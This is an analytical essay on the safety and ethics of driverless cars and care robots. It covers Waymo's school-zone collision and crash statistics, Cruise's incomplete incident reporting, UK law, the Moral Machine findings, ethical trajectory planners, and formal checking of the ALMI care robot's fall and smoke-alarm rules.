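On 23 January 2026, 11 days after the Austin incident, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a line of five cars waiting at a stop sign at about 8:30 am. The girl got out of the last car and ran across the road in front of it, from behind a large SUV. The Waymo, which had just dropped off a passenger outside the school, was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote helper called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the side of the road.

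Waymo said its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and cut the car's speed to under 6 mph before it hit her. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary report confirms the 17 mph and the braking but does not give the car's speed when it hit her.

If Waymo's figures are right, the difference in speed matters a great deal to the child, because impact energy rises with the square of speed. A car at 14 mph carries more than five times as much energy as the same car at 6 mph. A machine that reacts within a fraction of a second has an advantage when a child runs into the road.

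However, Waymo's comparison assumes that both drivers start at 17 mph. A careful person who saw children, a crossing guard and a row of waiting cars might already have slowed down. NHTSA opened an inquiry five days later, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), and asked whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time.

Waymo's own figures allow a rough test of how much the speed mattered. Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. For the Waymo, that amount was at least 17² − 6² = 253. For the modelled human driver, who starts braking later, it was 17² − 14² = 93. Subtracting these amounts from the square of a lower starting speed gives the square of the speed at which each would have reached the girl.

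| Speed before braking | Waymo's speed at contact | Attentive human's speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 to 12 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | 7 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops in time | 2 to 3 mph |

The table assumes the girl appears at the same distance and each driver brakes at the same point as before. A slower car travels a shorter distance before its brakes take effect, so the true speeds in the lower rows would be even lower.

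On these figures, the Waymo would have missed the girl if it had been going 2 mph slower. An attentive human who had slowed to 12 mph would have hit her at about the same speed as the Waymo did. Waymo's comparison supports its claim that the car brakes better than a person, but it can't show that the car approached the school as carefully as a good driver would have.

The car's speed of 17 mph was legal. The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, where many human drivers would have been going faster. But a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, and the reason for that lower limit, that children run into roads near schools, still applied. The car may have been speeding up as it left the slower zone. NHTSA plans to examine how the software is meant to behave around schools at these times, including whether it keeps to the posted limits.

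### What the crash statistics compare

One collision is weak evidence about whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers overall. In December 2025 the company claimed "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians" than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). This figure depends on how many miles the cars have driven and which human drivers the company compares them with.

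In a peer-reviewed article in 2025, Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. The miles were driven up to January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers adjusted the comparison for the kinds of streets on which the taxis drive and for injury crashes that people never report. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. The pedestrian figure fits the company's claim, since one-twelfth as many crashes is a reduction of about 92 per cent.

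For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 85 per cent, but the margin of error ran from 39 to 99 per cent because so few of these crashes occurred. Even a 39 per cent reduction would be a considerable improvement.

Waymo employees produced these results, so outsiders should try to repeat them. They can do this in part because companies must report driverless car crashes to NHTSA. The Los Angeles Times' analysis of federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles fell. The rate is the better measure of how safely the cars drive, though the total number of crashes also matters to people who live along their routes.

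The choice of human benchmark is more contentious. Police records include crashes by drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a car can beat the average and still drive worse than a sober person who pays attention. Suppose careful drivers have half as many injury crashes as the average. A fleet with 80 per cent fewer than the average would still have 60 per cent fewer than careful drivers, but one with 40 per cent fewer than the average would have 20 per cent more than careful drivers. Waymo would probably still compare well on injuries against a stricter benchmark, but a competitor with a smaller margin might not.

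The fair benchmark for a driverless taxi is the driver it replaces. That is the average driver or someone worse if the passengers are drunk and would otherwise have driven themselves home, and a sober professional if they would otherwise have taken an ordinary taxi.

Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo had paused its freeway service in May over the same problem, then recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. The DMV said the new incidents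 came after those corrections.

Waymo pointed out that the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. They would therefore not appear in a table of injury crashes, although road workers would have good reason to worry about them. The early mileage also provides little evidence about freeways, since Waymo began carrying passengers on them only in 2025. After the ban, Waymo suspended freeway rides in other states too.

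### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

People most want to compare deaths, but deaths are rare. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death (by the rule of three, 3 divided by 1.2 per 100 million). Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) with a slightly lower death rate and got 275 million miles.

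Any real fleet will be involved in some deaths, and showing that it is safer than human drivers then takes much longer. Suppose driverless cars kill half as many people per mile as human drivers. Over 1.7 billion miles, about 20 deaths would be expected with human drivers and ten with the driverless fleet. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have 12 deaths or fewer only about 4 per cent of the time, so a count that low would be fairly convincing evidence that the fleet is safer. A fleet that is twice as safe would have about a four in five chance of recording 12 or fewer. Over fewer miles, its record could easily fail to show the difference.

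NHTSA noted in October 2025 that Waymo had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. At that pace, driving 1.7 billion miles would take about 16 years. The fleet has grown since, so it should take less time.

Three problems complicate this comparison. The national death rate includes rural highways, so it may be a poor guide to city streets. It's also unclear which deaths to count. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco crashed into a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Safer software in the taxi would not have prevented that death. Finally, the cars' software changes, so a good record with one version is weaker evidence about the next. The update that made the cars drive past school buses came after they had already covered 100 million miles.

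For now, regulators have to rely on injuries, which are frequent enough to measure, and on incidents such as those in Austin, which can reveal a fault before it kills someone. They depend on companies to report both.

### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her too, and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as an impact from the side, so the taxi began to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. It dragged the woman, who was underneath, about 20 feet and reached about 7 mph, leaving her with severe injuries.

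Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible, because a stopped car blocks traffic and may cause another crash. But a human driver who had just hit someone would have got out to look before moving. Cruise's engineers had programmed the software to pull over without giving it a reliable way to detect when it should not.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they met officials. According to the law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, the staff meant to rely on a video to show the dragging and did not mention it themselves. A poor internet connection interfered with the playback in some meetings. The California DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop, but Cruise disputed this at the time. The company's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

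On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits after determining that the company's cars could not safely operate without a human driver, as Blad notes. It also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the cars' safety. In 2024 Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

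Waymo's conduct in Santa Monica compares well with Cruise's in San Francisco. Its car stayed put after the impact until a helper gave it directions, and the company told NHTSA about the collision the same day. NHTSA is nevertheless examining what the car and the company did after the collision, which is sensible because the woman in the Cruise case suffered some of her injuries after the car had stopped.

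### Britain's careful and competent driver

American federal law mostly sets standards for vehicles and leaves the regulation of drivers to the states, so no national rule specifies how well a driverless car must drive. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without such cars.

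The phrase comes from existing law. British courts convict people of careless driving if they fall below what is expected of a competent and careful driver, so the act holds the machine to roughly the standard that already applies to people. That standard excludes comparison with drunk drivers, and a company would not help its case by showing that five other motorists had passed the same school bus. In a case like the one in Santa Monica, an inquiry might have to consider whether the car slowed down near the school as well as how quickly it braked, because a careful and competent driver does both.

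The standard is still vague. The act gives no crash rate for careful and competent drivers, and no country keeps separate statistics on them. The safety principles will have to define the phrase in terms engineers can test. A company's cars might meet the standard on average, yet one might still do something no careful driver would, such as drive into a closed construction site. The act leaves regulators much of the hard decision about whether to accept such failures in exchange for a good average.

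It is clearer about who is responsible for the driving. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives itself. If someone sits in the car ready to take over, she can't be prosecuted for what it does while it is driving itself, though she must take control when it signals her to and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If nobody has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. A company in Waymo's position could therefore need both an authorisation and an operator's licence, and it would have difficulty blaming a wrong "No" on the helper who gave it.

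Regulators will be able to fine these companies, order them to change their practices and suspend their authorisation. The act also makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold it, and senior managers can be personally liable. These provisions fairly directly address what Cruise did. A 2018 law makes the insurer compensate people injured by a self-driving car before recovering the money from the manufacturer, so victims don't have to prove which part of the software was at fault.

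Most of this had not yet taken effect when Waymo's cars were passing buses in Austin. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme. It planned to bring the full act into force in the second half of 2027.

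## How a self-driving car should share out unavoidable risk

A careful driver who overtakes a cyclist while another car approaches has to decide how much room to leave on each side. Leaving more room for the cyclist brings the two cars closer together, which lowers the cyclist's risk but raises the risk to the people in the cars. A driverless car's software has to make the same trade-off, and occasionally every path it could take may end in a collision.

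Nobody can supervise these choices as they happen. Waymo's helper in Austin had time to answer because the car was standing still, but a car about to crash may have only a second, as in Tempe. People therefore have to decide in advance how the car should act.

Deciding in advance also changes the moral position. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a government-appointed panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others, said that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably. A programmer can't plead an emergency, since she has months to think. But she doesn't know who will be on the road, and her choice applies to every car that runs the software.

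### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to find out what the public wants from such software is an online game called the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by players in 233 countries and territories. Each player saw pairs of outcomes for a driverless car about to crash and clicked on the one they preferred. In one pair, the car's brakes have failed, and it can either stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy.

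The game varied nine factors. Players chose between humans and pets, more and fewer lives, young and old, women and men, fit and less fit people, and people of high and low social status. The scenarios also varied whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

Players' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than for old ones, so players spared the young in roughly three out of four choices between the two.

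Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern groups by the similarity of their players' preferences. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern group, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern group, which consists mainly of Latin American countries and some countries with French influence. The Southern group also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing women. Players in all three groups moderately favoured people who crossed legally.

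With forty million decisions, the sampling error is tiny. The country groups also broadly match established cultural maps, so the answers were not just noise. But people chose to play, and the sample probably overrepresents internet users with an interest in technology. Players also knew for certain who would die and who was a child or a doctor, which no car's sensors can establish.

### When people can choose equal treatment

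The game did not let players choose to treat people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program driverless cars, and gave about half of them that option. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. Of those who could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9 per cent did so. About 80 per cent wanted equal treatment for children and elderly people.

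In a reply printed with the comment, the Moral Machine team objected that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. One could just as accurately describe equal treatment as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray used less flattering wording in a second study, support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions. Support was still 92.6 per cent for gender and 84.7 per cent for social status, but 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

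The team also had unpublished answers from 585,531 players who had used sliders to state how much each factor should count, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Most players still favoured the young and the law-abiding. For gender, fitness and status, the most common choice was equal treatment. Each slider started at an estimate based on the player's earlier choices, which may have influenced the final setting. Together, the results suggest that people want cars to save more lives and to ignore gender, fitness and status, but that their preferences about age depend on how they are asked.

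### What the German commission forbids

Rule 9 of the commission's 20 rules prohibits any distinction between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, which conflicts with the preference for the young. Rule 7 requires cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

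In Rule 9, the commission also forbids offsetting victims against one another, yet says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It reconciles the two by comparing such programming to vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand, because nobody knows who those few will be. By the same reasoning, a car may follow a rule that minimises casualties if the rule lowers every road user's risk equally, but it may not kill an identifiable bystander to save five others.

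The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can save only some of them. It recommended further study.

### Why a majority does not settle the matter

Bigman and Gray argue that if the Moral Machine had made players choose between black and white people, it might have revealed a racial bias, but no one would conclude that cars should act on it. A majority can favour something that wrongs a minority, and a vote on whose life counts for less is a clear example.

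Everyone who is old has already had the chance to be young, so a rule that favours the young may treat people equally over their whole lives. This is a serious argument for sparing the young, and its strength doesn't depend on how many people chose to spare the child. But it offers little to a 70-year-old whose risk rises when the rule takes effect.

Public opinion still has a role. Awad and colleagues warn that people may refuse to use or tolerate cars whose rules they reject, and a safer car can't save lives if nobody accepts it. They don't claim that policymakers must follow public opinion, but a government that forbids distinctions by age will have to justify that rule when a car kills a child. Where several rules are morally permissible, it is also reasonable to let the public choose among them.

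### Whether crash dilemmas are the right question

Many philosophers doubt that these dilemmas deserve so much attention. The dilemmas derive from the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Basl and Behrends observe in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that such accident scenarios have dominated the debate.

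In Justice Everywhere's *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich calls it a mistake to treat unavoidable crashes as trolley problems. One difficulty is that the scenarios require a car with too little control to avoid a collision but enough to choose its victim. Himmelreich considers extreme situations a distraction from mundane ones, such as approaching a crosswalk. Mundane situations affect everyone in a city, so the city has to agree on how to balance competing interests in them.

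Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids similarly argued in 2016 that planning how a self-driving car should behave differs from a trolley problem in three ways. Many people plan the car's behaviour in advance, rather than one person choosing on the spot. They know only the probabilities of the outcomes, which a trolley problem treats as certain. They may also have to answer legally for the result, a question that does not arise in a trolley problem.

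Awad and colleagues reply that society needs to agree on how to resolve dilemmas however rare they are. That is true, but it doesn't show the matter is urgent. Azim Shariff, a co-author of the study, gave Inside Science a better answer. Over millions or billions of trips, a car's exact position on the road determines whether more cyclists or more passengers die, even though it seems to raise no ethical question on any single trip. He calls this the statistical trolley problem.

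Shariff's reply largely accepts Himmelreich's point that ordinary driving matters most. The remaining dispute is whether designers can learn anything about small risks from people's answers to questions about certain death. Those answers may show that people care how many lives are saved, but a designer who knows that a player would save five pedestrians over one passenger still doesn't know how many extra centimetres a cyclist should get.

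### Overtaking a cyclist

Suppose a driverless car with one passenger overtakes a cyclist while another car, carrying only its driver, approaches. The software can keep close to the cyclist or move towards the centre line. In this invented example, if the car keeps close, it hits the cyclist 10 times in a million overtakings and the oncoming car 2 times. If it moves towards the centre line, it hits the cyclist 5 times in a million and the oncoming car 8 times. A collision with the cyclist seriously injures the cyclist 60 per cent of the time, and a head-on collision seriously injures each car's occupant 50 per cent of the time.

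| Serious injuries per million overtakings | Close to the cyclist | Close to the centre line |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 5 × 0.6 = 3 |
| Passenger | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 8 × 0.5 = 4 |
| Oncoming driver | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 8 × 0.5 = 4 |
| Total | 8 | 11 |
| Highest risk to one person | 6 | 4 |

When a self-driving car overtakes a cyclist, it can stay close or move further out. Over a billion overtakings, moving out spares 3,000 cyclists from injury but injures 6,000 more people in cars. A designer who wants the fewest injuries therefore keeps the car close to the cyclist, while one who wants to protect whoever faces the greatest risk moves it out.

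The case for the lower total is strongest if people don't know which of the three they will be, because it then lowers each person's average risk too. But many people do know, such as someone who cycles to work every day, owns no car and so bears the cyclist's risk again and again. The German commission's comparison with vaccination doesn't fit well here, because neither position lowers everyone's risk equally.

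A defender of the cyclist can add that he endangers others least and has no car body to protect him. The passenger chose the ride and benefits from the overtaking, so it seems fair for her to carry more of its risk. The oncoming driver is harder to account for, because she is in her own lane and gains nothing from the manoeuvre, yet her risk quadruples if the car moves out.

The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the road is clear, which would delay its passenger but remove most of the risk to all three people. Much of the risk that a car shares out can be avoided if the passenger can arrive later.

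### A planner that weighs the principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; journal version 2023) describes software that applies such considerations. The planner generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk on each path by multiplying the chance of a collision by the likely harm. It estimates harm from speed, mass, the angle and point of impact, and whether a vehicle protects the person. It ignores age and gender, as the German rules require.

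The planner then rules out any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk. In one example, overtaking a cyclist is too risky, so the car stays behind. Among the remaining paths, the planner chooses the one with the lowest combined score for risk, lost time and discomfort, then repeats the process a moment later. If every path is too risky, it considers only risk.

The planner uses four principles to evaluate risk. It considers the average risk to everyone, the differences in risk between people, and the greatest harm anyone could suffer, and it gives less weight to risks to road users who are responsible for the danger.

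In the overtaking example, the average risk is 8/3 close to the cyclist and 11/3 near the centre line. The average difference in risk between two people is 10/3 in the first position and 2/3 in the second. If the planner multiplies this difference by a weight *w* and adds it to the average risk, the two positions score (8 + 10*w*)/3 and (11 + 2*w*)/3, and the planner chooses the position with the lower score. The car keeps close to the cyclist if *w* is below 3/8 and moves out if it is above, so whoever sets *w* decides who gets hurt more often.

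The principle about the greatest harm has no effect in this example. Moving out halves the chance that the car hits the cyclist, but the principle depends on how badly a collision could hurt someone, whatever the probability, and he could suffer the same injury in both positions. It protects the worst-off in a different sense from the last row of the table.

Counting differences in risk between people can also favour making some of them worse off. Suppose a third position left the cyclist's risk at 6 but raised each car occupant's from 1 to 4. The risks would be more equal, but nobody would be safer. If equality had a weight above 1, these two terms together would still favour the third position over keeping close to the cyclist. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and it is a good reason to keep that weight low or to rule out such paths separately.

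The responsibility principle is the most contentious. It could give less weight to the risk faced by someone like Herzberg, who crossed the road outside a crosswalk. Geisslinger and colleagues never reduce that weight to zero, and they want the principle to discourage pedestrians from stepping out on the assumption that the car will stop. But they concede that software can't easily tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. A small child who runs into the road isn't responsible either.

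### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish planner, which accounted only for the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which did not account for risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much lower risks than the selfish planner, while the car's own risk was similar.

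The simulated accidents gave a less clear result. For pedestrians and cyclists, total harm was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, perhaps because there were few accidents. The other road users in the simulation didn't react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility principle. They weighted the remaining principles equally as an example and didn't claim that these weights were right.

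Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that this approach still measures risk only from the car's point of view. A driver who has a driverless car in her blind spot can't predict what it will do, even if its software has located her exactly. The researchers' planner therefore also estimates how uncertain others are about the car's next move. In 683 simulated scenarios, balancing risk among all road users raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent compared with selfish driving, and cut the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent.

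A planner that considered only other people's risk did worst overall. It put the car in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer, so self-sacrifice is a poor general rule for a car. These results are limited because the other vehicles again didn't react and the researchers set the level of uncertainty by hand.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a system on recorded traffic that included pedestrians and cyclists. The system learns to make progress while keeping a measure of risk based on Geisslinger's below a limit. They report lower risk than with the methods they compared it to. People still have to choose the limit, and it may be harder to work out why the car left a cyclist so little room with a trained system than with a formula.

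### Who should choose the weights

A manufacturer has a reason to favour the people inside its cars, because they are its customers. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest that countries, cultures or even individual users might set different weights, and that all road users should agree on them. Individual settings are hard to reconcile with such agreement, because a passenger could make herself safer by putting a cyclist at greater risk.

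The German Ethics Commission wanted guidance on programming to be public and reviewed by an independent body. This form of human oversight suits decisions that nobody can check in the moment, but reviewers would need to see more than the weights. Two cars with the same weights will behave differently if one underestimates how often it hits cyclists. Regulators would also need injury figures for each kind of road user, as in Waymo's published comparison with human drivers, because total injuries can fall while cyclists' injuries rise.

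## A care robot that must decide whether to call for help

A robot that finds its user lying on the kitchen floor has minutes to respond, whereas a driverless car may have only a second before a collision. The robot can therefore ask the user whether she wants help, but its designers still have to decide in advance what it should do if she says no or doesn't answer.

ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) is a research project that built a prototype care robot for people living at home with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The prototype is a TIAGo, a mobile robot with an arm made by PAL Robotics, to which the project added software for perception, speech and planning. The researchers chose its two tasks with potential users and carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona. The robot helps the user cook a simple pasta dish by fetching ingredients and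 reminding them of each step, and it calls emergency support after a fall or in a fire.

People who fall don't always want the robot to call for help. A woman who has slid off a chair may only need a few minutes to get up, and she may fear that her family will use another fall as a reason to move her into a care home. Calling anyway overrides her wishes, but if the robot doesn't call, she may be left on the floor with a broken hip.

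### From a principle to a rule

Calinescu and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of York, use the ALMI robot to illustrate their method for building norms into a machine. They call these norms SLEEC, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. The method has five stages:

1. Engineers list what the robot can sense and do. Some abilities raise concerns, as a camera does about privacy. Norms may also require extra abilities. A robot that can tell its user is unwell, for example, needs a way to call someone.
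2. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers turn general principles into rules.
3. Software checks the rules for conflicts and gaps.
4. Engineers build the rules into the robot's training data and into guardrails, which are programs that block or require certain actions while the robot is running.
5. Engineers verify that the robot's design obeys the rules.

The team can return to an earlier stage to fix a problem. If it still can't complete a stage, it should not deploy the robot.

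Autonomy, like dignity, is too abstract to program directly, so Townsend and colleagues look for a proxy that a machine can detect. For autonomy, the proxy can be assent, such as a spoken yes that the robot's voice recognition picks up. Unlike consent, assent doesn't require the person to understand what she is agreeing to, so it is easier to detect but a weaker sign of what she wants.

The group writes its rules in a simple language close to English. Each rule names an event and the response it requires, often with a time limit. A defeater, introduced by "unless", cancels or replaces that response under some condition. Under the ALMI rule for falls, when a person is on the floor, the robot must call emergency support within four minutes, unless she does not assent, in which case it must not make the call for four minutes.

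An exception to a rule can have its own exception. Townsend and colleagues describe a robot that helps people dress and opens the curtains when its user asks. If the user is undressed, the robot refuses and explains why, but if refusing would leave her highly distressed, it opens them. These rules reflect a judgement that avoiding severe distress matters more than privacy, which in turn matters more than following an instruction.

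### When the smoke alarm sounds

Another ALMI rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. This rule and the rule about falls are each sensible alone, but they can conflict. If the user falls at noon and refuses help, the robot must not call before 12:04. But if the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, the robot must call by 12:03.

If the alarm sounds *s* minutes after the fall, the robot must call within *s* + 2 minutes of the fall. When *s* is less than 2, that deadline comes before the ban on calling ends, so the rules are incompatible. If the alarm sounds later, the robot has some time in which it may call, but it would still have to wait for the ban to end while the kitchen filled with smoke.

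Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as four minutes in their table of rules but as three in their discussion. With a three-minute ban, the rules would be incompatible only if the alarm sounded within the first minute.

The researchers' repair cuts the ban to one minute. The earliest possible deadline after a smoke alarm is two minutes after the fall, so the robot always has at least a minute to call. But the robot now must respect a woman's clear refusal of help for only one minute. After that, the rule neither forbids a call nor requires one.

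A second defeater that lifts the ban whenever there is smoke would resolve the conflict without weakening her refusal in any other situation. Calinescu and colleagues describe much the same priority in explaining how to build the guardrails. If the smoke alarm takes priority in the guardrails, shortening the ban seems unnecessary.

### The person who cannot answer

An unconscious person does not assent, so the original rule requires the robot to treat her like someone who has refused. Calinescu and colleagues fix this by applying the ban only when the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot must then also be able to tell whether someone is responsive, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and using its sensors to look for a reaction.

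| Person on the floor | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Responds and agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Responds but does not agree | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Does not respond | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

The repair can easily get lost when engineers turn the rule into software. When describing the guardrails, Calinescu and colleagues say the repaired rule blocks a call unless the person assents, omitting the condition about responsiveness. A programmer who worked from that sentence would bring back the original fault. The sentence is probably just a loose summary, but it shows the need for verification in the fifth stage, which should catch such an error.

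The robot may need a few minutes to reach the person and ask her, but four minutes is a long time if her heart has stopped. The checking software can show that two time limits are incompatible, but judging whether either is short enough takes medical knowledge.

### How the two checkers work

The method uses two kinds of checker. Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*, describe one that compares rules in pairs. It models each rule as a small machine that allows some sequences of events and blocks others, with a clock tick for each unit of time. It then runs two of these machines together and searches for a point where one requires an event that the other blocks, which is how it finds the clash between the fall and the smoke alarm.

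The same checker looks for redundant rules. In an example about a firefighting drone, one rule requires an alarm when the drone starts filming near a person, and another requires that alarm within two seconds. A drone that obeys the second, stricter rule also obeys the first, so the designers can drop the first.

Comparing rules in pairs can miss a fault that only appears when several rules apply together. It also can't show whether the rules achieve what people want from the robot. Feng, Townsend and colleagues therefore test the whole set at once in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024). Their software translates the rules into logical formulas and checks whether any possible sequence of events would satisfy all of them.

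To look for gaps in the rules, people specify an outcome they want to prevent, such as the robot leaving an unconscious person on the floor without calling for help. The rules are insufficient if some sequence of events obeys all of them and still contains that outcome. To look for excessive restrictions, people specify something the robot must be able to do, such as calling for help when a person is unconscious. The rules are too strict if no sequence that obeys them allows it. The software then traces the logical proof back to the rules responsible and highlights them in language close to English.

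The software checks questions thoroughly, but people have to come up with them. It can find the fault in ALMI's fall rule only if someone has entered the need to help an unconscious person. If a team never considered this case, both checkers could find no problems.

Feng and colleagues tried their approach on nine systems, including care robots and drones that detect tree disease. Eight people with technical and non-technical backgrounds wrote 233 rules, and the software helped find 62 faults in them. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a later version of the tool. Its developers also tried it with eight stakeholders in a preliminary study to see what help people needed to write sound rules.

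These results show that experts often write faulty rules and that software can help them find the faults. Finding out whether the repaired rules make anyone safer or more content at home would take a trial with people living alongside the robot.

### A call that comes too late

In the fifth stage, engineers check whether the robot's control software follows the rules. They draw a diagram of the software, and a checker searches it for any sequence of events that breaks a rule. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a design that made the robot finish its current task before it dealt with an emergency.

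In the checker's counterexample, it is mealtime and the user isn't busy, so the robot tells her it is time to eat and goes to fetch the ingredients. She falls, but the robot continues its errand for three minutes before abandoning it. Another two minutes pass before she agrees to a call for help and the robot makes it. The call comes five minutes after the fall, which exceeds the rule's four-minute limit even though she wanted help and no equipment had failed.

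The fault is easy to overlook because finishing one task before starting another is usually good design. Someone who tested the robot by lying down while it stood idle would see it respond in time. The checker finds the fault because it also covers falls that happen during an errand. Once the engineers have corrected the diagram, other tools can generate code from it, which avoids some of the errors people make when coding by hand.

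### What a proof about the model leaves out

The proof assumes that the robot knows whether someone is on the floor, whether she is responsive and whether she assents. In a real home, it has to infer all this from cameras and microphones. Yaman and colleagues note that software may have to combine a user's heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice to infer that she is distressed. A robot that infers wrongly can follow its rules exactly and still do the wrong thing.

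Suppose a robot detects 95 per cent of falls, and is also right 95 per cent of the time when it judges whether the person is responsive and when it interprets their answer. If the errors are independent, the robot gets all three steps right in about 86 per cent (0.95³) of falls in which the person answers. It would mishandle about one in seven of these falls even if its rules and control software had no faults.

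False alarms are a problem too. If the user falls twice a year but the robot mistakes kneeling at a cupboard for a fall once a week, only about one detection in 27 is a real fall. Asking "Are you okay?" should identify most of the false ones. But if she has taken out her hearing aid, the robot may interpret her silence as unconsciousness and send for help. People who receive many false calls may become slower to believe them.

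The home also differs from the model. Someone may have closed a door between the robot and the kitchen, or the internet connection may be down. Calinescu and colleagues suggest testing the robot in detailed simulations of its surroundings, but they say that formally linking these simulations to the rules needs more research.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a separate program to make a robot follow rules while it operates. The program monitors the robot's situation, determines which rules apply and sends the robot the actions they require. Their example is a humanoid robot that supports people with diabetes during exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre.

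One of its nine rules covers a patient who stops exercising. The robot waits a minute before showing the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages him, and if it has already done that, it asks what he would like to do. If the exercises have caused him a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The researchers ran 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the program required the expected action in every one. The average delay was 76 milliseconds, which is negligible for a robot that has minutes to act. This is good evidence that the program applies the rules as written. But the researchers simulated what the robot perceived, so the tests didn't measure how often a real robot would misjudge its patient.

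The researchers tried a sample rule on a real humanoid robot, which carried out the right actions. The ALMI rules depend on time limits, which this prototype does not yet enforce. The researchers want a robot's ordinary programming, not its ethical rules, to deal with severe physical problems, but the ALMI example treats the response to a fall as an ethical matter because the user may refuse help.

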